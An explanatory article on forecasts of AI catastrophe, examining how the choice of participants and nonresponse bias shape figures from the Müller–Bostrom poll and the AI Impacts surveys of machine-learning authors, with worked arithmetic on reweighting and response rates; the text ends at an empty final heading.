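# Who takes part in forecasts of AI catastrophe, and how far that changes the result

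## Who takes part, and how that changes a forecast

A forecast of AI catastrophe is a person's or group's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will kill a large share of humanity. Many studies use a threshold of 10% of the people alive. Others use extinction, and the research group AI Impacts asks about extinction or disempowerment, meaning a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. People in the field call all of these probabilities p(doom), short for "probability of doom". There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so every published figure is a judgement or a summary of many judgements, and it may change a good deal depending on who supplies them.

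In September 2026 these numbers reached the general press. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed this alongside estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) added 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and the view of Yann LeCun of AMI Labs, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

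Each of those figures is one person's opinion. Hubinger's is his own and not Anthropic's, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out. The figures also changed as people repeated them. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) credited the 10% to a "whistleblower", which fits Coxon rather than Hubinger, and moved the deadline to 2030. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gave the period as "this decade", but the article gave it as the next decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly"; the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction. Reporters also tend to quote people who are famous or who have just said something alarming,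 so a colleague of Hubinger's who privately put the risk at 0.1% would probably not have been quoted.

Groups of forecasters also disagree. The Irish Times contrasted two groups. Nine expert forecasters gave 30.5% to an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, while a much larger group gave 2.1% to one that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of this century and 0.38% to extinction by then. Experts on a standing panel of the Forecasting Research Institute gave 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave 10%, but to a catastrophe within five years that causes at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Some of the spread comes from these different thresholds and deadlines, and much of the rest presumably comes from differences between the people asked.

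### From a population to a pool

The pool of a forecast is the set of people whose answers or trades enter it. The target population is the wider group whose view the forecast is supposed to represent, such as "AI researchers". Entry rules are any conditions that decide who can take part. People who can take part then make a series of choices that determine whether they end up in the pool.

Eligibility rules are the first limit on who takes part in a survey. For its latest survey, which ran in December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues for AI research. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, cites the survey's authors as saying that staff at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

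Identity and location restrict participation mostly in forecasts that involve real money. Some prediction markets require proof of name, age and address before a person may trade, an identity check the industry calls "know your customer", or KYC. Some block people who appear to be in certain countries or states. Surveys seldom do either, but they miss qualified people who are left off the invitation list. Open websites have no such list, so their forecasters are people who happen to hear of the site and like making forecasts.

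A forecast includes only the invited people who choose to answer. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about one in ten. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. People can also drop out when a forecast takes months or a panel questions them repeatedly. Those who stay may have more time than those who drop out, or care more about the subject.

Someone then has to combine the pool's forecasts into a single number, called an aggregate. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their count, so a few answers near 100% can raise it a lot. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, so it doesn't change if the highest answers become more extreme. In the AI Impacts survey, the same set of answers about extinction or disempowerment had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. A prediction market produces a price instead. Traders buy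 and sell a contract that pays, say, a dollar if the event happens, and people read a price of 7 cents as a probability of about 7%. Traders who stake more money move the price more, and marginal traders, who trade for profit whenever the price looks wrong, may offset the skew in a pool.

### When the worried answer more often

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who answer differ in their views from the people who ignored the invitation. Let *p* be each person's chance of answering and *y* the estimate that person would give. The bias in the mean of the answers is then, to a close approximation,

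$$\text{bias} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,\,y)}{\bar{p}}$$

or the covariance between a person's chance of answering and their estimate, divided by the average chance of answering. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) *Science and survey management*, an article that Statistics Canada published, cites Bethlehem's work of 1988 for this approach, which treats answering as a matter of chance. If worried and unworried people are equally likely to answer, the covariance is zero and so is the bias, even where nine in ten never reply.

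Take an invented population of 1,000 people. Of these, 200 put the risk at 30% and 800 put it at 2%, so the true mean is 7.6%. Everyone gets the survey. Suppose the worried answer at a rate of 30% and the others at 10%. Then 60 worried people and 80 others reply, and the mean of their answers is

$$\frac{60 \times 30\% + 80 \times 2\%}{140} = 14\%$$

which is nearly double the true figure. The formula gives the same gap. The average chance of answering is 0.14. The average of *p* times *y* is 1.96 percentage points, and subtracting 0.14 × 7.6 = 1.064 leaves a covariance of 0.896. Dividing by 0.14 gives a bias of 6.4 points.

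The median is still 2%, because 80 of the 140 answers are 2%. It is the safer aggregate up to a point. But if half of the worried people answer, their 100 answers outnumber the other 80, and the median jumps to 30%.

| Worried who answer | Others who answer | Replies | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 7.6% | 2% |
| 30% | 10% | 140 | 14% | 2% |
| 60% | 20% | 280 | 14% | 2% |
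| 50% | 10% | 180 | 17.6% | 30% |
| 10% | 30% | 260 | 4.2% | 2% |

The result depends on the differential response, which is how many times likelier one kind of person is to answer than another. If the worried are three times likelier to answer, the mean is 14% whether 140 people reply or 280. Once they are more than four times likelier, the median jumps from the unworried group's estimate to the worried group's, because the unworried outnumber the worried four to one. (Real opinions vary more smoothly than this, so a real median would usually shift gradually.) The skew can also run downward. Researchers who find the subject silly might ignore the email, but they might also be the keenest to record their objection, and then the mean comes out too low.

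Trying to get more replies can make a survey's result less accurate. In the example, when the response rate among the worried rises from 30% to 50%, the overall response rate rises from 14% to 18%, but the mean moves further from 7.6%. *Science and survey management* warns that pursuing the easiest cases can have this kind of effect, because it brings in more people like those who have already answered. The US National Academies note that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people may also increase the bias of some estimates.

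The same arithmetic works for the other stages. Anyone excluded by an entry rule has a *p* of zero. For everyone else, the chance of ending up in the pool is the chance of being invited, times the chance of answering, times the chance of staying, so small differences at each stage multiply. If worried people are 1.5 times as likely to get through each stage, they are almost 3.4 times as likely to be in the final pool, and the mean in the example comes out near 15%. In a real survey, nobody knows what the people who didn't respond would have said, so an analyst has to assume how response rates varied with opinion or work out bounds on how large the bias could be.

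It is tempting to think that a big enough survey solves the problem. It doesn't. As the textbook chapter *Unit non-response* puts it, nonresponse bias does not disappear as the sample grows. In the example, the luck of who happens to reply moves the 14% mean by about one percentage point either way. In a population of 100,000 with the same mix and the same response rates, some 14,000 people reply and that wobble shrinks to a tenth of a point. The 6.4 points of bias are all still there. In general, if *b* is the error that everyone in a pool shares, *s* the typical size of the errors that they make independently of one another, and *n* their number, then

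$$\text{expected squared error of the average} = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

and adding people shrinks only the term with *n* in it. Averages beat individuals, often by a lot, when most of the error is of the independent kind. They help much less when the members of a pool came in through the same door or learned what they know from the same few books.

### Representing a population and being near the truth

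So far we have judged forecasts against the mean forecast of all 1,000 people. That works for checking a claim about a population, such as "AI researchers put the risk at 14%", but not for finding out how large the risk is. Even if all 1,000 answered without bias, their mean of 7.6% could be far too high or far too low, because the whole population may share an error. Suppose the best possible reading of the evidence would give 15%. The skewed pool's 14% would then be more accurate than the full population's 7.6%. If the best reading would give 1%, the skewed pool's forecast would be the less accurate of the two. We therefore can't judge whether a forecast is right by whether the pool that made it is representative.

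Checking a forecaster's accuracy normally takes many forecasts and their outcomes, because about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made experts accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting. Nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction if it came true, and Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" in that case.

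In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3% to extinction by AI before 2100, and superforecasters gave about 0.4%. If humanity is still here in 2100, we will learn very little about which group was right. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* argues that survival would hardly be evidence either way. Survival has a probability of 97% on the experts' forecast and 99.6% on the superforecasters', so a person who found both equally credible would move only from 50:50 to about 50.7:49.3 in the superforecasters' favour. A hundred independent risks of the same kind would separate the forecasts much better, because the chance of seeing no disaster at all would be about 5% if 3% were right for each, and 67% if 0.4% were. But we can observe only one future. If a catastrophe killed 10% of people, the survivors could still score the forecasts of it, but the deadlines for those forecasts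 are also 2050 or 2100.

One partial way round this is to forecast smaller harms. Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks from losses of money or of a thousand lives, which we can observe. But nobody has tested whether people who are good at predicting these smaller harms are also good at predicting the end of civilisation.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not rely on these probabilities because no validated model or method supports them. This objection concerns accuracy, and it seems hard to answer at present, but surveys still record what people believe. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and thinks highly of it, and the objection is specifically to forecasts of existential risk.

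Superforecasters are the obvious candidates for anyone who cares more about truth than representation. The idea goes back to the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He gathered checkable forecasts from many experts and waited for the outcomes. According to the Arabic version of Harford's column, the resulting 2005 book reported that the specialists were no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts. In a second book, written with Dan Gardner in 2015, Tetlock described a select group who did much better, whom he named superforecasters. In studies of AI risk, the word means people whom organisers picked for their high accuracy on short-range questions in earlier tournaments.

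The case for trusting such a pool rests on its forecasting record, since it is deliberately not representative of any group. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, describes that record as accurate "over short time horizons", and a question about 2100 falls far outside it. The habits that help with next year's elections, such as starting from base rates and distrusting dramatic stories, may help here too, or they may mislead when the event has no precedent. AI forecasting systems have a similar gap in their record. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, credits them with equalling the best humans on traditional questions but says that we have yet to learn how this success decays on other types.

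Effective altruism (EA), a movement concerned with doing the most good, raises the opposite worry. Many of its members worry about AI risk, and studies of AI risk have often recruited from it. A study that finds its experts through EA networks is likely to reach worried people more easily than unworried ones, which is the covariance in the formula above. EA members have also read many of the same arguments, so they may share errors that averaging doesn't remove. But some of them have thought about the question for longer than almost anyone else. If the arguments are sound, a pool full of people who know them could produce a more accurate forecast, even if the pool is badly unrepresentative of AI researchers.

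## The 2012–2013 poll of four AI groups

In 2012 and 2013, two philosophers at Oxford sent a short questionnaire about the future of AI to about 550 people in four groups. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an average probability of 18% for an "existential catastrophe". The group averages ranged from 6% to 24%, and readers can use them to recalculate the overall average for a different mix of people. When the poll went out, Nick Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of machines that far outperform humans, and the invitation said he would use the results in it.

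Earlier polls were smaller or vaguer. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, asking among other things about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial, but they answered in words rather than probabilities. Polls at two specialist conferences in 2009 and 2011 received only 21 and 35 replies.

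### Who the organisers asked

Vincent Müller had organised a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI) in Thessaloniki in October 2011. More than a year later he and Bostrom wrote to all 88 participants, and 43 answered. Most of this group did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy.

The AGI group came from two conferences held together in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom hosted one on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities rather than skill at one task) and organised the other, on its impacts and risks. They announced the poll there and sent it out about ten days later, and 72 of the 111 attendees answered.

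The organisers had much weaker ties to the other two groups. The Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN) is a professional body that admits only published researchers. The organisers couldn't get its members' individual addresses, so they wrote to the mailing list, and 26 of about 250 members replied. For the TOP100 group, they took the most-cited AI authors from Microsoft Academic Search, replaced those who had died with living authors, and looked for email addresses on the web. Of these 100 people, 29 replied. Müller and Bostrom think response rates differed because the conference-goers knew who was writing to them, while most people in EETN and TOP100 probably did not.

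The organisers defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They told respondents to assume that such machines will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The 18% is the mean probability respondents gave to existential catastrophe, not the share of experts who expect one. It has no deadline and assumes that the machines will exist. Someone who gives catastrophe 20% on that assumption, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the machines will ever exist, puts the chance of a catastrophe from them at 10%.

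| Group | People asked | Replies | Response rate | Share of people asked | Share of replies | Mean for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 16% | 25% | 18% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 20% | 42% | 24% |
| EETN | 250 | 26 | 10% | 46% | 15% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 18% | 17% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 100% | 100% | 18% |

The AGI group made up a fifth of the people asked but more than two fifths of those who replied, while EETN's share fell from nearly half to less than a sixth.

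### Changing the mix

Reweighting means keeping each group's mean and changing how much that group counts. If *m* is a group's mean and *w* its weight, with the weights adding up to 1, then

$$\text{aggregate} = \sum_{g} w_g\, m_g$$

If every reply counts equally, a group's weight is its share of the replies:

$$\frac{43 \times 18\% + 72 \times 24\% + 26 \times 6\% + 29 \times 8\%}{170} = 17.0\%$$

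If each group counts equally, the result is (18 + 24 + 6 + 8) ÷ 4 = 14%. If each group counts in proportion to the number of people asked, it is

$$\frac{88 \times 18\% + 111 \times 24\% + 250 \times 6\% + 100 \times 8\%}{549} = 11.9\%$$

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom also give a chance of "about one in three" that the outcome is bad or extremely bad. The same weights apply to this figure.

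| Weighting | Existential catastrophe | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 18% | 31% |
| By replies | 17% | 31% |
| Each group equal | 14% | 28% |
| By people asked | 12% | 25% |
| EETN and TOP100 only, by replies | 7% | 20% |
| PT-AI and AGI only, by replies | 22% | 36% |

The same 170 replies can give a figure for catastrophe from 7% to 22%, depending on how much weight each group gets. The wider figure, which also includes "on balance bad" outcomes, is steadier because the four groups roughly agree on those (12% to 17%) and differ mostly over the extreme outcome.

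Weighting the group means by number of replies should give the published 18%, but the result is one point lower. Rounding in the group means could raise it to 17.5% at most. The results page on the PT-AI website gives 19%, in a column that adds up to 110%. Perhaps some people left options blank and the software skipped the blanks instead of counting them as zeros, which would inflate the averages, and the organisers then handled blanks differently for the paper. They also counted anyone who belonged to two groups in both, so the numbers of replies may not be exactly the right weights. The one-point difference is small compared with the gap between 7% and 22%.

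The 12% figure adjusts for unequal response rates between the groups. The drop from 17.0% to 11.9% is exactly what the formula for nonresponse bias gives if each member is assigned their group's response rate and mean. This relies on the strong assumption that, within each group, the people who didn't respond would have given the same average as those who did. For EETN, that means applying the average of 26 respondents to 224 nonrespondents. If those 224 would have averaged 12% rather than 6%, the overall figure becomes 14%, and if they would have averaged 2%, it becomes 10%. With no assumption about nonrespondents in any group, the mean for everyone asked could be anywhere from 5% (if all nonrespondents would have said 0%) to 74% (if all would have said 100%).

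The 12% figure also doesn't represent any obvious population. A Greek professional association makes up 46% of the people asked because it had about 250 members, and a larger country's association would have far outnumbered everyone else. For a claim about leading technical researchers, the TOP100 group's 8% is the most relevant of these figures, although it comes from only 29 people. If one of them switched from 0% to 100%, it would rise by more than three points.

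The blog Slate Star Codex complained in 2017 that the poll had oversampled "weird futurist conferences". It compared the results with a larger survey of authors at mainstream AI conferences, who had given 5% to an extremely bad outcome. That is closer to the TOP100 group's 8% than to the overall 18%. (The 5% is a median and the 8% a mean, so the match is looser than it looks.)

### Agreement about timing

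The mix of groups has far less effect on the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence. The median year for a 50% chance of its arrival was 2040 in the AGI group, 2048 in PT-AI, and 2050 in both EETN and TOP100. However the four groups are weighted, the overall median would stay between 2040 and 2050.

Some of this agreement on timing comes from the use of medians, since the published figures for catastrophe are means, but the mean years are also close. The AGI group's mean year for a 50% chance was 2073 and TOP100's was 2072, yet the AGI group gave three times as much probability to catastrophe. (Individuals disagreed about timing far more than groups did, with standard deviations of 110 to 200 years.) The timing results alone would therefore mislead a reader about how much the choice of experts affected the answers on risk in the same questionnaire.

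### People who reject the premise

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought human-level AI unlikely or a confused idea would not reply. In their letter to the TOP100 group, they asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and was a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused anyway because he considered the questionnaire biased. He replied that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures and that even drawing up the questions was "a waste of time".

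To learn what other non-respondents thought, the organisers picked 28 at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from TOP100 expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's mean and median, and the one from PT-AI expected it earlier than the mean but later than the median. Müller and Bostrom found no support here for the worry that non-respondents expected a later arrival, though they admit that the sample is too small for confidence. This result deserves almost no weight, because 25 of the 28 still didn't respond, and anyone as hostile as Dreyfus would presumably be among them. The published comparison also covers only timing, not what the three thought about catastrophe.

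Some people objected to the premise but still answered. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, Tom Ziemke complained that most of the questions made sense only to people who believe that such machines are possible, and asked how anyone could interpret the answers of "non-believers" who had to assume they were possible. Seven respondents ticked "never" for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and 28 ticked it for 90%. The organisers left these answers out when calculating the average years, so some of the results excluded sceptics who had taken part.

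Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, commented on this poll but declined to take part in a later survey of AI authors after reading its questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually be built, which not every researcher accepts.

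These refusals bias different figures in different ways. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 80 answer and 20 refuse. Those who answer see a 90% chance that the machines will ever exist, and the refusers see a 10% chance. All 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 18% if the machines do exist. The conditional figure is then 18% with or without the refusers, but the overall chance of a catastrophe from such machines is 16% among those who answer and about 13% in the whole group. In reality, the refusers' conditional answers might be higher or lower than 18%, and it is hard to say what a person means by a probability that depends on something they consider impossible.

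### Selection or knowledge

Müller and Bostrom label PT-AI and AGI "theoretical" and EETN and TOP100 "technical", but report that the vast majority of AGI participants do technical work. Ignorance of how people build AI is therefore a poor explanation for the AGI group's 24%. Its members stand out for their commitment to general AI as a goal and for being interested enough to travel to a conference about it.

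Selection surely accounts for some of the gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard talk on AI risk, warns that people chose to attend and may have felt pressure to report higher estimates afterwards. Both concerns apply to the people polled by the organisers of a conference on AI risk ten days after it ended. Selection can also lower an estimate. Sam Freed, another respondent, said he wouldn't be in the field of human-like AI if he weren't strongly optimistic about the foreseeable future. If many technical researchers are like him, the 6% and 8% could be too low.

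The evidence on timing is ambiguous in the same way. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median forecast for human-level AI among predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, but concedes that greater expertise could also explain the difference.

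The two conference groups also seem to have given high figures for different reasons. AGI participants expected drastic change, whether good or bad. They put a combined 52% on the two extreme outcomes, compared with 28% in TOP100, and their median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level machines was 90%, compared with 50% in TOP100. PT-AI participants gave superintelligence only 60%, but they were more pessimistic about the effects of AI in general, putting 41% on the two good outcomes, compared with about 60% in EETN and TOP100. The explanation that the conferences were full of people who believe in rapid progress therefore fits the AGI group much better than PT-AI.

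In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell defended the poll using the TOP100 group rather than either conference. They pointed out that more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15% probability to a bad or extremely bad outcome. That is good evidence that concern reached well beyond the organisers' circle, but it doesn't explain why the AGI group gave catastrophe three times the probability that TOP100 did. The difference most likely reflects both selection and knowledge. The poll can't show how much each contributed, because each person was asked only once, so people who were already worried can't be separated from those the arguments persuaded.

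## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning authors

Two thirds of the replies to Müller and Bostrom's poll came from people who had attended conferences organised by one or both of them. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, instead invites people who have published at leading machine-learning venues, whether or not they have shown an interest in AI risk. It ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. In the last of these, published in September 2026, 51% of respondents put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Only about one in ten invitees replied, so the share among all invitees could be quite different.

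### How an author becomes a respondent

The organisers begin with a list of papers. In 2016 and 2022 the list came from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In the last two rounds it covered a year's publications at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The organisers look for an email address for every author and write to each one individually, rather than relying on colleagues to share a link.

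Grace describes the recruitment for the 2023 survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Authors got an advance announcement, an invitation and then many reminders, with an offer of $50 for taking part. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people's feelings about risk would have less influence on whether they replied. About 20,000 people got the invitation and 2,778 took the survey, a response rate that AI Impacts gives as 15%.

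People who open the survey can look at three pages of questions before they have to answer any, and only the third page mentions extinction. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

The survey software assigns most questions at random, each to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This keeps the survey short and lets the organisers try several wordings of the same question. Everyone gets a question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, where the worst outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end, each person also gets one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. One is about future AI advances in general, one is about humans failing to control advanced AI, and one is about the next 100 years only.

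In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general version, fewer than half of the respondents. The survey showed the question to a random sample of respondents, so the smaller number adds some random error but no skew. Some critics apparently concluded that the rest had refused to answer. Refusals could skew the result, because people may refuse for reasons connected with the answer they would have given, but they were rare within the survey. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered the question that people skipped most.

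Grace works out a worst case for these losses. Suppose the least worried 5% of respondents left before the end, and another 5% of the least worried skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the observed 45th percentile, which in 2023 was still 5%. Even in this worst case, losses among people who started the survey would not change the 2023 median, but the calculation doesn't cover the 85% in 2023, or the 90% in 2024, who never started it.

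### Four rounds

The first round had 352 respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave a 20% probability to an extremely good long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence and 5% to an extremely bad one. AI Impacts uses a more demanding definition of such machines than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the median for an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, though AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that Zhang and colleagues had found 2% on a similar question.

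The 2023 round was nearly four times as large as the one before, mainly because the organisers added four venues. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half still gave a chance of 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome.

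| Round | Venues | Respondents | Median for the worst outcome | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

(The medians for 2016 and 2022 are for "extremely bad" outcomes, and those for 2023 and 2024 are for extinction or disempowerment.)

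In the December 2024 round, AI Impacts discarded 472 of the 2,052 replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls that round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

The three versions of the extinction question drew 1,489 answers in total. According to Portfolio, the mean was 18.2%; 51% of these respondents gave 10% or more, and 26% gave 25% or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, evidently this one, as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 1% or less. Hanania takes the spread as a sign that the field can't agree on anything.

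On the general question, the median doubled from 5% to 10% in a year, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can sit at 5% when slightly fewer than half of them say 10% or more, then jump to 10% when a few more do. Opinion may well have shifted a little, since the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence also moved five years closer. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the two rounds, and a slightly keener pool of respondents could by itself raise the mean by two points.

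### What 51% of a tenth can show

After the 2023 round, a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* called nonresponse bias a serious problem. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked for numbers on how large the bias might be. The 2024 results allow some estimates.

Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the survey shows very little. A tenth of those invited replied, and 51% of them were "worried", meaning they gave a probability of 10% or more. These worried respondents make up 0.10 × 51% = 5.1% of everyone invited. If none of the nonrespondents are worried, the true share is about 5%. If all of them are, it is 5.1 + 90 = 95.1%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of people who didn't reply, so only a higher response rate could narrow it.

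Narrower results need an assumption about differential response. Let *s* be the worried share of the replies and *k* the number of times likelier a worried researcher is to reply than an unworried one. Each unworried reply then stands for *k* times as many people as each worried one, and

$$\text{true share} = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$$

With *s* = 0.51 and *k* = 3, this is 0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 1.47), or 26%. The overall response rate of 10% also determines how often each kind of researcher must have replied.

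| Worried researchers' likelihood of replying, relative to others (*k*) | True share worried | Worried who replied | Others who replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | 76% | 7% | 20% |
| equal | 51% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 times | 41% | 12% | 8% |
| 2 times | 34% | 15% | 7% |
| 3 times | 26% | 20% | 7% |
| 10 times | 9% | 54% | 5% |

The claim about "half of AI researchers" is therefore fragile. If worried researchers were only 4% likelier to reply than the others (*k* = 1.04, or response rates of, say, 10.2% and 9.8%), they would not be a majority. No survey of this kind could detect a difference that small, and random error alone is about two and a half percentage points either way. The looser claim of "roughly half", meaning 45% to 55%, holds only if *k* is between about 0.85 and 1.27.

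The claim of "a sizeable minority" holds up much better. For the true share to be below a fifth, worried authors would have to be more than four times likelier to reply than everyone else, with a quarter of them replying compared with only 6% of the rest. If they were ten times likelier, more than half of all the worried authors at six venues would have answered an unsolicited email that didn't mention risk. The true share could be as low as 5% only if every worried author had answered. These cases are arithmetically possible but hard to believe.

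In 2023, the share giving 10% or more also varied with the wording of the question, from 38% to 51%, which is about the effect of a *k* of 1.7. So even if everyone had responded, "half" would have described only the answers to particular questions. The outcome in the questions is also broader than press reports often suggest. As Scientific American recounted, headlines in January 2024 reduced the 2023 result to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Most of the questions behind that result also covered disempowerment. Grace accepts that it isn't clear how much probability respondents put on literal extinction, and some of their written comments were about other outcomes.

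### How lopsided the replies could be

Nobody has measured *k*, because that would require the opinions of people who didn't answer. Most of the indirect evidence suggests that *k* is fairly small.

Because the invitation was vague, most people who ignored the email never saw a question about risk, so the questions can't have put them off. Worry could affect their response only indirectly, such as through an interest in the future of AI or recognising the organisers. Some people do look at the questions and leave, but too few to change the result much. In 2023, 15% of those who looked left without answering. If the same share left in 2024 and none of them was worried, counting them would lower the 51% to 43%.

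AI safety researchers are a more obvious source of skew. AI Impacts concedes that they are probably more likely to take part, and a few people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But in 2023 only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer that almost anyone working on AI safety would give. If the share was the same in 2024 and all of these respondents gave 10% or more, removing them would lower the share giving 10% or more from 51% to about 45%.

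The organisers also looked at 2023 respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that people deeply worried about AI did not produce the median. It doesn't rule out a milder selection, in which people who find the future of AI exciting or alarming are more likely to spend a quarter of an hour on the survey than people who find it dull. In the poll of 2012–2013, enthusiasts for general AI gave high probabilities to both very good and very bad outcomes, so interest alone could raise the figures a little.

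For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a group selected mostly by interest in the topic. Before a talk on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question, and their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the 2023 authors. The students and others at Harvard also chose from ranges rather than typing a number, saw slightly different wording, and answered more than two years later. Even so, AI Impacts' respondents were very different from people who came to hear about extinction. In the 2016 round, half of the respondents to one question thought that the argument for an intelligence explosion, a rapid and uncontrolled growth in AI's abilities, was probably wrong.

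### Gender, region and experience

For the 2023 survey, the organisers looked up details of many people who hadn't replied and compared them with those who had. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. The resulting error is small because only about one in ten of the people invited were women. Their lower response rate would make them 6.6% of respondents instead of 10%. If the share of women giving 10% or more was, say, 20 points below men's, restoring the balance would lower the overall share by 0.7 points.

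Correcting for region would instead raise the risk figures, because researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who did reply gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report that they also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents. The median risk estimate was at least 5% whether respondents were educated in Asia, Europe or the United States, and whether they worked in academia or industry.

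Respondents in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years, so many of the "AI researchers" surveyed were near the start of their careers. The median answer across all respondents is therefore not a reliable guide to the opinion of senior scientists.

Judging from women's response rate, men were about 1.6 times as likely to reply, which is the largest of the gaps above. For *k* to be 3, a researcher's opinion on a subject that the invitation didn't mention would have to affect response far more than gender did. A *k* between 0.7 and 2 seems reasonable, which would put the true share of worried authors between about a third and three fifths. This range is a judgement, since opinion may influence response in ways that demographics don't reveal.

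### Refusals, money and the organisers' ties

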